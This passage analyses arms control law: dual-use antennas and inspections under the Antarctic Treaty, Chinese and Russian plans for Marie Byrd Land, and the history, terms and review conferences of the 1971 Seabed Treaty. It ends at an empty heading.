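On a permissive reading, the treaty regulates what people do rather than what technology they own. A 2019 article in The Conversation takes this view, arguing that dual-use equipment is lawful when it supports science or another peaceful purpose, though it acknowledges that nobody has tested the limits. The article followed news that the Australian Defence Force wanted to use military technology in Antarctica, and it also defended Australia's activities. Norway's foreign ministry has taken a similar position, telling Folket i Bild that the treaty does not prohibit downloading civilian data such as maps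 and weather, even if armed forces can also use them.

The treaty gives the permissive side a good argument. Article III requires parties to exchange scientific results from Antarctica and make them freely available, so any army can read them. If later military use were enough to make research unlawful, a state could break Article I just by publishing its results as Article III requires. The United States also wanted the treaty even though its intelligence agencies had foreseen that Soviet forces might use such data.

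An antenna's civilian use does not make its other uses lawful, because the ban is not limited to "purely" military uses. An antenna that a government installed to send commands to a weapon would still be unlawful even if glaciologists sometimes used it.

The most defensible test is why a state installed the equipment and how the state uses it. A dish that receives civilian weather pictures passes easily. A satellite navigation reference station probably passes too, since billions of civilians use the navigation systems, and a rule against BeiDou receivers would also apply to GPS and Galileo receivers. It would be much harder to defend controlling a military satellite from Antarctica or recording another country's rocket telemetry for an intelligence service.

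A government caught doing the latter might reply that listening harms nobody. The United States has long argued that "peaceful" uses of outer space include any that are not aggressive, which covers spy satellites. Antarctica also has monitoring stations that listen for nuclear tests elsewhere in the world, according to The Conversation. However, those stations belong to an international system that shares its data with its members. Article I of the Antarctic Treaty prohibits military measures whether or not they are aggressive, so the American argument about space is hard to apply there.

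Governments tend to judge rivals more strictly than themselves. Russia regularly accuses Norway of violating the Svalbard Treaty of 1920, which forbids using the islands for "warlike purposes", and in 2025 it named SvalSat as a dual-purpose facility. Norway responds by pointing to its permit system, which requires a permit for each satellite. The Russian complaint about SvalSat and the American complaint about Chinese stations in Antarctica rest on the same argument: the equipment could help an army, so its scientific purpose may be a cover. If that argument is too weak to show that Norway has violated its treaty, the case against China also needs further evidence.

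### What inspectors can and cannot find out

An inspector can count the antennas at a station, measure them, and photograph the receivers and cables. These checks rule out some activities, because a small fixed receiver cannot follow a rocket and a dish with no transmitter cannot send commands to a satellite. An engineer can tell from the hardware roughly which radio frequencies an antenna handles. Inspectors can also ask to enter locked rooms, and a refusal would breach Article VII.

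Inspectors can learn much less about how the operators use the equipment. Software determines which signals a modern receiver records, and an operator can change it in seconds. Stations usually get a day or more of warning before an inspection, which is enough time to change the software and point a dish somewhere harmless. Many dishes sit inside domes that protect them from the wind and hide which way they point. Even when operators demonstrate the equipment honestly, inspectors see only what the antenna is doing that day.

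The data are harder still to follow, because they pass by satellite to computers in Beijing, Oslo or Washington, where Antarctic inspectors have no rights. Outsiders also cannot easily detect eavesdropping from a distance, since a receiver does not broadcast a signal as a transmitter does. Intent is hardest to establish, because the same engineer may install the same equipment for a weather service or an air force.

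Because Article III requires states to share scientific results, other parties can ask what an antenna has contributed to science. A large dish with no published results after several years would look suspicious. Published results would not rule out a second, secret use, but they would show that the stated purpose was real.

Muntean suggests starting with the information governments already hold from past inspections and reports. If that is not enough, the parties could add questions about dual-use equipment to the online exchange system, and inspectors could compare the answers with what they find. Bateman wanted states to report both soldiers and civilian contractors whose work is essentially military. Both proposals depend on governments filling in the forms, and most already leave the section on military equipment blank.

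Based on Norway's permits, a more specific question would be which satellites each party's antennas serve. If parties disclosed this, other governments could look up who owns the satellites and when they pass overhead. An inspector who saw a dish tracking something else would have a reason to ask why. A state could still lie about signals it records between passes, but its false schedule would have to fit the orbits of real satellites.

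### The plans for Marie Byrd Land

In March 2025, China and Russia each announced plans to build in Marie Byrd Land, a remote part of West Antarctica that no state claims. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian* describes both plans. China would finish a station for 25 people at Cox Point in 2027. Russia would reopen Russkaya, a station 11 miles (18 km) away that closed in 1990, and add a new station and a runway for long-haul aircraft.

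CSIS considers it highly probable that China and Russia coordinated their plans for stations in Marie Byrd Land, given the timing and how close the sites are. The two countries already work side by side in the Larsemann Hills, where Russia operates an airfield near China's Zhongshan station and they have drilled deep into the ice together. The new stations would give each country a presence in all seven claimed sectors and in the unclaimed one.

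There is a strong case that the plans are lawful. The treaty allows states to work anywhere in Antarctica, and no international body has to approve a new station. A builder must assess the environmental effects and let the other parties comment, and China has already submitted a draft assessment. Cooperation between neighbours is also normal. Muntean and Sánchez, in *Increase Collaboration with South America to Protect U.S. Antarctic Interests*, write that the Chinese-Russian plan is "certainly not prohibited", though they think it worth monitoring. Both want a larger American presence in Antarctica, so they had no obvious reason to favour China and Russia.

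The runway raises the same concern about airfields that Admiral Burke had in 1958, but that does not make it unlawful, and the United States and Italy have Antarctic runways too. The site's remoteness is a more practical problem. Few other countries work in Marie Byrd Land, so the two stations would have hardly any neighbours to notice unusual activity, and inspectors would need a ship or aircraft able to reach one of the least visited coasts in the world.

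Progress on the Chinese station has been slow. In November 2026 China's 43rd Antarctic expedition left Hainan with three ships and more than 600 people. Its tasks include surveying and mapping for the station's support facilities, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Sets Out a New Posture on Environmental Protection in Antarctica* (2026). With this work still to do, completion in 2027 looks ambitious. China denies any geopolitical motive for its new stations, but *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, counts rivalry with the United States in space among the main reasons for China's interest in Antarctica.

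### China's Antarctic law of November 2026

As that expedition was setting out, China adopted its first law devoted to Antarctic activities, 43 years after joining the treaty. Most parties already had such laws. China's law has 59 articles and deals mainly with the environment. It requires researchers to assess the effects of their projects, protect wildlife and plan for waste. Chinese research, shipping and tourism in Antarctica will need permission.

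The law could make dual-use equipment easier to control. A permit system lets officials in Beijing ask what an antenna is for, as Nkom does in Norway. But Nkom regulates a company that sells services to many customers, and it publishes its findings. The Chinese state would mostly be issuing permits to its own institutes, and foreign governments would learn about them only if China published the permits or shared the details through the treaty's information exchange.

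One aim of the law is to protect the "security" of China's activities, assets and other interests in Antarctica, according to *China Adopts Law on Antarctic Activities and Environmental Protection* (2026), a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. This could refer to rescue, fire safety and protection against theft, which every station needs. A suspicious reader might see a basis for guarding stations or keeping foreigners away from sensitive equipment, though the reported text does not say that. China could not lawfully use armed guards or locked doors for either purpose, because a national law does not release a state from Articles I and VII of the Antarctic Treaty. The next foreign team to ask for access to the antennas at Qinling or Zhongshan will find out how Chinese officials interpret the clause.

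## How the Seabed Treaty was agreed in 1971

On 1 November 1967, almost eight years after twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, Malta asked the United Nations to reserve the ocean floor for peaceful purposes too. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union turned the request into a much narrower ban, which left most military uses of the seabed lawful.

### Pardo's proposal

Much of the speech by Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, was about minerals. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo described metal-rich nodules lying on the Pacific floor like potatoes, and oil companies drilling in ever deeper water. He expected the few countries with the necessary technology to divide the seabed among themselves.

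Under the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, a coastal state had rights over the neighbouring seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as anyone could exploit its resources. Each advance in drilling therefore gave coastal states an argument for claiming more of it.

Pardo thought weapons would speed up the process. A country with a military installation on the ocean floor would want to keep foreign ships away, and would end up claiming the water above too. Pardo quoted an unnamed expert who predicted that within ten years "we will carve out rather large chunks of the ocean" for national defence and deny other nations access. Rivals would then hurry to occupy the best sites.

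The proposal aroused some suspicion. An American congressman asked who had put Malta up to it, and "why the rush?" Pardo replied that nobody had, and that governments should consider the matter before events became irreversible.

The General Assembly set up a committee on the seabed in December 1967 and made it permanent a year later. But the two superpowers wanted to discuss weapons at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Conference in Geneva, which they co-chaired. In March 1969 Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent Henry Kissinger a study in which several government departments warned that if the United States held back in Geneva, the 42-member UN committee might "seize control of the issue" on less favourable terms. Because the talks moved to Geneva, the two governments with the most to lose from a broad ban wrote the drafts.

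### Weapons designed for the ocean floor

Military planners had some reason to be interested in the seabed. Missiles were becoming more accurate and carrying several warheads each, which made silos on land easier to destroy. Deep water would hide a missile and protect it from blast. Pardo cited a two-week-old magazine report that "certain quarters" were considering putting nuclear missiles, fired by remote control, in sunken capsules off the coasts of potential enemies. He also imagined anti-missile bases on undersea mountain ranges, from which a defender might hit an incoming missile before its warheads separated.

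American intelligence agencies took such ideas seriously enough to ask whether they could detect such weapons. Their estimate of August 1968, which Smith's study summarises, covered single missiles in capsules, missile-launching vehicles, unattended nuclear mines, and fixed launch sites, including sites that a state might reach by tunnelling from the shore. Carl Austin, at the US Naval Ordnance Test Station in California, had already proposed that kind of construction in 1966. His Rock-Site concept involved hollowing out manned bases in the rock beneath the ocean floor.

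The study reported that the United States had no plans or programmes for putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, and that doing so did not appear to be worth the cost. The American and Soviet navies could already hide missiles better in submarines. By 1967 the United States had 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles, and the Soviet Union was bringing a new class of missile submarines into service.

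An enemy that finds a submarine has to keep following it, but one that finds a fixed launcher can return at any time to place a charge beside it or try to raise it. A submarine's crew can also repair the missiles and receive orders. An unattended capsule would need a reliable communications link through seawater, which blocks most radio signals, and every visit by a maintenance vessel might reveal its location.

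Mobile launchers that crawled along the seabed would have avoided some of these problems. Nobody had deployed one, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want a treaty to ban them.

### The rival drafts of 1969

The Soviet Union presented a draft treaty in Geneva on 18 March 1969, and the United States followed on 22 May. The main differences, and the eventual result, were:

| | Soviet draft | American draft | Final treaty |
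|---|---|---|---|
| **What is banned** | All military uses of the seabed | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their fixed launching platforms | Weapons of mass destruction, and facilities specifically designed to store, test or use them |
| **Where the full ban begins** | 12 miles from the coast | 3 miles from the coast | 12 miles from the coast |
| **How parties check** | All installations open to inspection, on a reciprocal basis | Observation without interference, then consultation | Observation without interference, then consultation and any further steps the parties agree on |
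| **Submarine-listening arrays** | Banned | Lawful | Lawful |

The Soviet draft was closer to what Malta had asked for, and to the Antarctic Treaty, but it would have required the United States to give up far more than the Soviet Union. The US Navy had fixed listening devices to the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, American officials regarded these as essential to national defence. The Soviet draft would have required the United States to remove them, whereas the Soviet Union would mostly have had to agree not to install military equipment in future.

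The inspection clause was just as one-sided. In a paper of 22 April, the Joint Chiefs wrote that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation, and that the Soviet Union was thought to have "little or nothing" there to inspect. Ware (1969) forwarded the paper to the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, and pointed out that opposing any inspection reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that arms control agreements should include it.

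The Chiefs opposed any seabed treaty, seeing "a potential for grave harm" in it. They conceded that it was too early to know whether the United States would ever need weapons on the seabed, but they wanted to keep the option. The United States led in marine engineering and had easy access to two oceans, while the Soviet Union had poorer access to deep water but more than twice as much land on which to disperse its missiles. A ban would therefore remove an American advantage at sea without affecting the Soviet advantage on land.

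They also doubted that anyone could enforce it. According to the intelligence estimate, the United States would probably notice a deployment in the open ocean before many of the weapons were ready. In enclosed seas, a few missiles could probably remain undetected for some time after they became operational. The chance of finding unattended nuclear mines was minimal.

Keeny and Halperin, who worked for Kissinger on the National Security Council staff, wrote in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* that the Chiefs' own staff expected the president to overrule the Chiefs, who would therefore fight over the wording. The Chiefs wanted to ban only fixed weapons, start the ban at 3 miles, and have no inspection clause. Smith's agency wanted to ban all nuclear weapons on the seabed from 12 miles out, with inspection. Keeny and Halperin thought none of these points was of overriding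 importance, since the United States would end up compromising on them anyway.

The American draft mostly followed the Chiefs' wording. Adrian Fisher, who presented it in Geneva, defended the 3-mile limit by noting that it would add roughly 2 million square miles (5 million square kilometres) to the banned area. The added area was close to shore, where the temptation to place weapons might be greatest. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969) also includes Fisher's argument against full demilitarization. He thought it impractical to treat the seabed like Antarctica because navies have fought in the waters above it for almost all of recorded history.

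But Fisher did not mention another reason for the 3-mile limit. The United States still recognised territorial seas only 3 miles wide, while about forty countries claimed 12. If every coastal state had 12 miles, more than a hundred straits would fall inside territorial seas. American negotiators were willing to accept 12 miles only in return for a right to pass through the straits and fly over them. The Chiefs feared that using 12 miles in an arms control treaty would concede the wider limit without securing that right. They knew that 3 miles would be "extremely difficult to negotiate", but thought that proposing it would at least test how much Moscow wanted a treaty.

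The Soviet Union claimed a 12-mile territorial sea, so with a 3-mile limit the ban would have applied to 9 miles of seabed that it considered its own territory, and foreign governments would have had a right to observe its activities there. The American draft would also have permitted nuclear weapons near the Soviet Union. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) told American diplomats that the wording preserved an "alliance option", under which the United States could place weapons in an ally's territorial waters if the ally agreed. The diplomats were to confirm this only if asked.

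### The bargain between the superpowers

On 19 August the Soviet co-chairman in Geneva offered a new draft that dropped full demilitarization and banned only weapons of mass destruction. In return, the United States would have to accept the 12-mile limit. *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, suggests two motives for the Soviet move. Moscow may have wanted to show that it took the new Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament talks seriously, and to keep arms control in Geneva, away from the political pressures of the General Assembly. This is an American interpretation, and a simpler explanation is that the United States was never going to remove its listening arrays, so full demilitarization was useful to Moscow only as propaganda.

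Smith urged Washington to accept quickly. Most American allies preferred 12 miles, and if the offer lapsed, the Soviet Union could return to a popular position that it knew the United States would reject. Smith was also willing to let the preamble refer to further negotiations, as a "face-saver" for the Soviet government.

The United States accepted the 12-mile limit in September and concentrated on the wording. The Soviets wanted to delete "fixed" from the description of what was banned. The Americans agreed on condition that the negotiating record treated submarines as ships, even when they were anchored or resting on the bottom. If asked, American diplomats could add that this did not exempt vehicles that could move only in contact with the seabed. The Chiefs therefore lost their crawling launchers. Keeny and Halperin had predicted this in April, when they expected Washington to give up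 the launchers if the Soviets dropped their demand for a ban on other military activities.

The two governments presented a joint draft on 7 October 1969. By then the Geneva conference had more members and a new name, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. The sponsors cited Antarctica and outer space as evidence that states could prevent an arms race in a new environment, but they proposed much less for the seabed than the Antarctic Treaty had achieved.

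### What other governments obtained

Most countries did not help write the joint draft, and those outside the Geneva conference had little time to study it. The superpowers circulated a revised version on 30 October. At the UN General Assembly in November, Tanzania, which was not a member of the conference, pointed out that it had first seen the revised text that day. The Assembly did not adopt the draft that year.

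After further talks, the superpowers submitted another joint version on 23 April 1970, according to the American Society of International Law's *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Draft Treaty* (1970). They revised it once more before the final vote. The basic bargain survived all three revisions, but other governments gained several concessions.

Coastal states worried that foreign powers would use verification as an excuse to interfere on their continental shelves. The final text obliges anyone checking compliance to respect a coastal state's right to explore and exploit its shelf. It also lets the coastal state and other parties in the region join any consultations about suspicious activity there. Smaller states, which doubted they could check compliance themselves, won the right to seek help, including through the United Nations.

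The smaller powers also resisted treating a narrow ban as the final step. The American text of September 1969 mentioned future negotiations only in the preamble and left out the review conference that the United States had proposed in May. The final treaty has both in its binding articles. Article V commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on further measures to prevent an arms race on the seabed, and Article VII required a review conference after five years. The Article V commitment is weaker than it sounds, because states can negotiate in good faith for decades without reaching an agreement.

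Latin American governments had a particular interest in Article IX, which preserves any obligations a state has under a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Their region had created one in 1967.

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with two abstentions. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries claimed jurisdiction over 200 miles of sea. Article IV leaves such claims unaffected, but the treaty gives other parties a right to observe activities on the seabed from 12 miles out, including seabed that these governments regarded as their own.

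### Article I: the ban and its exceptions

The treaty's main obligation, in the first paragraph of Article I as printed by NTI, is that parties will not "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, on the ocean floor or in the subsoil beneath. Emplanting a weapon means burying or embedding it, and emplacing it means putting it in position. Neither word covers a missile aboard a submarine passing through the water above. It is less certain whether they cover some newer underwater vehicles.

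The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. American officials also counted radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

The ban also covers launchers, structures and other facilities "specifically designed" to store, test or use these weapons, so even an empty nuclear missile silo on the seabed would break the treaty. If the treaty had banned only the weapons, a state could have built a whole launching system, given three months' notice of withdrawal, and then added the warheads. Inspectors would also have had to prove that a warhead was present, whereas under the agreed text a recognisable launcher is itself evidence of a violation.

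The United States added the word "specifically". Other governments might otherwise have argued that any large structure capable of holding a nuclear weapon was illegal. The wording keeps a general-purpose platform or a power reactor on the seabed lawful, but it lets a state accused of building a launcher claim that it designed the structure for something else. American negotiators also wanted the record to show that the article, unlike the Antarctic Treaty, did not prohibit nuclear explosions for engineering.

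The second paragraph also applies the ban to the seabed zone, the belt that extends 12 miles from the coast. Within this zone, the ban does not bind the coastal state or cover the seabed beneath that state's territorial waters.

A country with a 3-mile territorial sea shows how the exceptions work. The treaty does not stop that country from placing nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its shore. Other parties may not place them between 3 and 12 miles out, even with its permission. The ban does not apply to them within 3 miles, so an ally could install weapons there if the coastal state agreed. Without that consent, the ally would be violating the coastal state's sovereignty.

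The United States had proposed this paragraph because, if the ban had started at 12 miles, a foreign navy could have put a nuclear mine 4 miles off a country with a 3-mile territorial sea without breaking the treaty. Most countries now claim the full 12 miles, so the strip between the two limits has largely disappeared. The treaty still allows a country to place weapons in an ally's waters, which now usually extend to 12 miles.

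The third paragraph forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce "any State" to do what the first paragraph bans, and "any State" includes countries that have not joined. If a party sold a non-member a launcher designed for nuclear missiles on the deep seabed, the seller would breach the treaty, but the buyer would not.

### Article II: measuring 12 miles

Article II of the Seabed Treaty sets its limit at the outer edge of a zone defined in the 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone. In that zone, which extends up to 12 miles from the coast, a state can enforce its customs, immigration and health rules. Using this limit avoided the argument about territorial seas, because a government could accept it without accepting anyone's claim to a 12-mile territorial sea.

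Negotiators also had to agree on where to measure the 12 miles from, which was harder. Along a simple coast the line follows the shore at low tide, but a state may draw straight lines across some bays and around islands, and all the water behind those lines counts as internal. A state that drew its line across the mouth of a large sea could therefore exempt the whole seabed inside it from the ban.

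The Americans suspected the Soviet Union of planning to do this. It claimed the White Sea as internal waters, and the Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet interpretation of the law could also cover the Sea of Okhotsk, a far larger body of water on the Pacific coast. American intelligence would have had most trouble finding missiles in enclosed waters like these. In September 1969 the United States proposed measuring from the low-water line everywhere, which would have brought most of this seabed under the treaty.

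It did not get this rule. Article II instead refers to the 1958 convention's provisions on measurement and to international law in general. The convention allows straight lines in some places and makes an exception for "historic" bays without defining them. Under Article IV, joining the Seabed Treaty does not commit a party to accept or reject another's claims. The two superpowers could therefore sign the same text and still disagree about whether it covered parts of the Soviet coast.

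### The nuclear-armed states that stayed outside

The treaty came into force on 18 May 1972 with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as members. France and China, the other two countries that had tested nuclear weapons, had not joined. American officials had not expected China to take part, and argued that a Chinese weapon on the seabed would be no more dangerous with a treaty than without one, because American retaliatory forces were already overwhelming. India joined in 1973, a year before its first nuclear test, and China joined in 1991.

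France has never joined although, according to the 1969 study, it had suggested a "non-militarized" seabed, which would have been a broader ban. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined either. None of the four is known to have put a nuclear weapon on the ocean floor, but doing so in international waters would not break this treaty.

### The charge that the ban was empty

Critics complained that the treaty banned something nobody planned to do, and the American files support them. The March 1969 study listed the absence of any seabed weapons programme as a reason to sign. The treaty was also useful to the superpowers partly because it could take the place of a more difficult one. The study expressed the hope that seabed talks would give the Geneva conference something to debate and "reduce pressures for premature efforts" on harder subjects, such as a comprehensive nuclear test ban.

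A related complaint was that the ban left out the military activities actually taking place. Mongolia, a Soviet ally, told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that the joint draft had "fallen short" of the worldwide desire for a fully demilitarized seabed. American officials had foreseen this objection and expected unfriendly governments to treat the omission of conventional weapons as proof that the United States meant to deploy them. Some also argued that "peaceful purposes" ruled out all military use, but the American representative had told the UN seabed committee in August 1968 that the phrase did not exclude military activities generally.

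Fisher replied in Geneva that an agreement would be much more difficult, and perhaps impossible, once deployments had started, so it was better to accept a limited ban now and improve it at the review conference. His argument is not evidence that a deployment was likely, and the parties have not widened the ban since.

The study also argued that putting missiles on the seabed would create suspicion. If either superpower began doing so, the other would have trouble counting the missiles or telling what they were for, and might overreact. The study also warned that less advanced countries might use crude nuclear devices on the seabed to blackmail a neighbour. This argument is weaker, because a government planning nuclear blackmail would have little reason to join the treaty or obey it.

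The Joint Chiefs valued the option of seabed weapons enough to fight for it inside the government, which is some evidence that the ban was not completely empty. But military staffs often resist giving up options, and the Chiefs could not name a weapon they wanted to build. They also lost less than they had feared in April 1969. The final treaty gave nobody a right to enter an American installation, and it left the United States thousands of square miles of seabed along its own coasts where it could still deploy nuclear weapons.

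## Observation, consultation and review under the Seabed Treaty

Article III of the Seabed Treaty sets out what a party can do about something suspicious on the ocean floor, from watching it to taking the matter to the UN Security Council. In the treaty's first eleven years no party went further than watching, and there is no public sign that any has done so since.

### The steps of Article III

Any party may observe what the others are doing on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast, provided it does not interfere. It does not need permission and does not have to tell anyone. At the Geneva talks in October 1969, the American delegate, James Leonard, said that ships and submersibles could come right up to an installation, because the high seas are open to everyone, but that their crews could not go inside it or open equipment. He argued that entry would be costly and, because of the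 pressure in deep water, could destroy the installation and kill people.

Under the treaty text reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, if a party still has "reasonable doubts" after observing an activity, it and the state responsible must consult each other. If the doubts persist, the doubting state must notify all the other parties. Those concerned then cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include inspecting the object. Parties in the region, and any others that ask, may take part. Afterwards, the state that began the process sends all parties a report.

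The words "as may be agreed" weaken the duty to cooperate, because a suspected state must consult but can reject every procedure that the others propose.

If observers cannot tell who owns an object, the state with doubts about it must notify the parties in the region and any others that might know, and ask them about it. If their answers identify a party as the owner, that party must consult and cooperate as usual. If nobody can identify the owner, the state with doubts may inspect the object. It must invite the parties in the region, and any others that want to help, to take part, but it does not need their consent.

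If a serious question remains after these steps, a party may refer it to the Security Council, which "may take action" under the UN Charter.

### An unmarked structure at 3,000 metres

Suppose a survey ship from a small country that is party to the treaty is mapping the ocean floor 300 miles from land. At a depth of 3,000 metres, its sonar picks up a steel cylinder the size of a bus. A camera shows a hatch at one end and a cable running into the mud, but no markings. The crew may photograph the cylinder from every side and return as often as they like, but they may not cut the cable or force the hatch, because another party could be using the cylinder lawfully.

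The government must next ask who owns the cylinder. A party that knows ought to say so, but the treaty has no penalty for keeping quiet. If nobody comes forward, the government that found it can inspect it. The owner could protest that opening the cylinder interfered with its activities, but it would have to admit ownership to do so.

An owner with something to hide would therefore do better to claim the cylinder and call it an earthquake sensor, because inspection would then require its agreement. The owner would have to meet diplomats from the state that found the cylinder, and later from any other party that wanted to attend, but it could offer them another look at the outside and refuse to open the hatch. It could also delay, since Article III sets no deadlines.

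The finder could then go to the Security Council, where a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If no permanent member backed the owner, the Council could demand an inspection and impose sanctions if the owner refused. A veto could end the process if the cylinder belonged to the United States, Russia, China or Britain, or to a close ally of one of them. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, and this rule might cover a request for an inspection. But it does not apply to sanctions, and permanent members have often voted anyway.

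A veto cannot keep the subject off the Council's agenda, because setting the agenda is a procedural matter. The finder could publish its photographs, which might embarrass the owner into opening the hatch. If the owner still refused, the finder's suspicions would remain unresolved, and its only remaining option would be to withdraw from the treaty.

The finder would have even fewer options if the owner were a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, such as France or Pakistan, because that state would have no duty to consult. The finder could still look at the cylinder from outside and complain to the Security Council, both of which it could have done without a treaty.

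### Why smaller states objected

In 1969 very few countries could have found such a cylinder. The US Navy had located the sunken Soviet submarine K-129 about 5,000 metres down in the Pacific in 1968, and in 1974 the CIA raised part of it with a ship that posed as a deep-sea mining vessel. Most governments had no comparable equipment and would have to rely on the superpowers to check a treaty meant mainly to restrain the superpowers.

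India's delegate asked how anyone could verify the ban if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or let others into its installations. Canada proposed a stronger procedure, under which a state that still had doubts after consultation failed could give notice and inspect without interfering, with access to the installation as a last resort. Countries without the equipment to do this could ask for help through the UN secretary-general.

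The United States replied that violations would be easy to see. As FAS summarises the argument, a structure that could handle nuclear weapons would be large and elaborate, a state would struggle to hide its installation, and one or two weapons would not be worth breaking the treaty for. The argument is good for a missile force but weaker for nuclear mines, which could be small.

The final text includes the appeal to the Security Council and a clause on outside help. A party may verify by its own means, with the full or partial assistance of any other party, or through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. A country may therefore ask a stronger navy to look on its behalf, but the clause does not oblige any navy to agree. The helper would also decide how much of what it found to share. During the Cold War, a government worried about a Soviet or American installation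 could ask the other superpower for help. The United Nations had no submersibles, so a government that suspected its own protector had no obvious source of help.

### The review conferences of 1977 and 1983

Only the first review conference was compulsory. It met in Geneva from 20 June to 1 July 1977, and 42 of the treaty's 63 parties attended, along with three states that had signed but not ratified. According to the disarmament yearbook of the United Nations (1983), the conference concluded that the parties had faithfully observed the treaty. It also noted that nobody had presented information about major new technology that might affect the treaty. The Dutch delegate found this disappointing and said it was hard to believe there was nothing to report, since that would imply there was no military activity on the seabed at all. Japan submitted a working paper on verification procedures,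 which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the conference records.

The parties had the same arguments at the second conference, held from 12 to 23 September 1983. Forty-five of the 73 parties attended, along with four signatories and two observers. Japan, Morocco and Romania were among those that wanted to add international mechanisms to Article III, because most parties could not verify anything alone. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official documents, replied that the existing text was broad enough.

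The parties made a small concession to the critics in the conference's final declaration, which they adopted by consensus. They interpreted Article III as allowing parties to set up temporary groups of experts, open to every party, to look into a complaint. This would give a small country a place in the discussion, although the suspected state would still have to agree to the group.

Technology caused a sharper dispute. Before the conference, the UN secretary-general asked the three depositaries for papers on relevant developments. The Soviet Union and Britain answered that they had no such information. The United States acknowledged important scientific advances but saw none that affected the treaty.

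Sweden gave the conference several examples of what it had in mind. Oil companies were putting chambers with air at normal pressure on the ocean floor. A state might build similar shelters to supply submarines with food and weapons. It could also load missiles into a floating chamber in its own waters, then tow it out during a crisis and lower it to the seabed. Small remote-controlled vehicles were also improving quickly. Sweden did not accuse anyone of planning these things, but thought the parties should examine what had become possible.

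To collect such information, Sweden proposed a UN expert study, the Netherlands proposed using the UN's disarmament research institute, and Hungary proposed an expert group under the Geneva disarmament conference. All three depositaries opposed the Swedish and Dutch ideas, and the United States and Britain also opposed Hungary's. The parties settled for asking the secretary-general to gather material from "officially available sources" and publish it in the UN yearbook, so the governments that had just declined to supply information kept the most useful material.

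The depositaries may have meant only that nothing had made nuclear weapons on the seabed more attractive, which was probably true. But they also had the most military equipment underwater, and so the most to lose from a wider inquiry.

Delegates also disagreed about the new UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which had opened for signature in December 1982 and extended coastal states' rights far beyond 12 miles. Australia and the United States wanted to ensure that the convention did not shrink the area covered by the weapons ban. The United States also wanted the declaration to leave open the possibility of enlarging that area, but the parties could not agree on the wording. They agreed only that the convention did not change anyone's obligations under the Seabed Treaty.

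### The review conference of 1989

The third conference met from 19 to 28 September 1989, again found that the parties had kept to Article I, and produced a new statement. According to the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *General and Complete Disarmament* (1989), all the parties confirmed that they had not put weapons of mass destruction on the seabed outside the treaty's zone of application and had no intention of doing so. This area is the coastal belt, where the treaty lets a state place nuclear weapons off its own shore. The statement is not a legal obligation, but a government that broke it would have misled every other party. Article III gives no right to check it, because observation under the treaty begins at 12 miles.

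The draft resolution also asked the secretary-general to report on relevant technology, including dual-use equipment, by 1992 and every three years after that until a fourth conference met. On 15 December, the Assembly adopted its resolution, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1989), without a vote. The request for information seems to have produced little. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1992) on further seabed measures was five pages long and passed on replies from governments.

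### The promise to keep negotiating

Sweden had pressed in 1969 for what became Article V, the promise to negotiate further seabed measures. Its delegate warned that people might take a partial treaty as approval of whatever it left out.

The 1977 conference asked the disarmament negotiators in Geneva to take up further measures promptly. The following year the Soviet Union said it was ready to discuss how to start talks on demilitarizing the seabed. The United States answered that it saw no arms race there and no need for talks. In 1983 the parties recorded that negotiations "have not yet taken place" and repeated the request. They reaffirmed the promise to negotiate in 1989, but have added nothing to the treaty since.

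The American refusal to start talks is hard to reconcile with a promise to continue negotiations in good faith. The Soviet Union risked little by offering talks, however, because the United States was no more willing than it had been in 1969 to give up its listening arrays.

The two superpowers did agree on one further measure in SALT II, the strategic arms treaty they signed in June 1979. It would have barred both from developing, testing or deploying missile launchers that were fixed to the ocean floor or could move only in contact with it. The ban also covered the beds of internal waters, so neither country could have exempted its own coast. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the START I treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, contained a similar ban. These bans applied only to the two sides and did not cover conventional weapons other than missiles.

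### Why no fourth conference has met

The 1989 conference agreed that the next one would meet no earlier than 1996. The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, discussed further seabed measures informally in 1992 and found no need for a fourth review, according to NTI. Ten parties can still request one, but UNODA's list of review documents ends in 1989.

The parties had little to review. By 1983 no party had made a complaint, proposed an amendment or withdrawn, and the end of the Cold War made a race to arm the ocean floor look even less likely. A conference costs money and would probably have repeated the old dispute about listening arrays. The parties have more to discuss in 2026, including whether the treaty covers Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon. But any declaration would probably need Russian and American agreement, and governments may doubt that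 a meeting would get it.

The long gap matters because the treaty has no permanent staff and no other regular meeting. In Antarctica, a government can raise a concern at the yearly Consultative Meeting without making a formal accusation. A party to the Seabed Treaty has to approach the suspected state directly, so it may prefer to say nothing.

### What the silence proves

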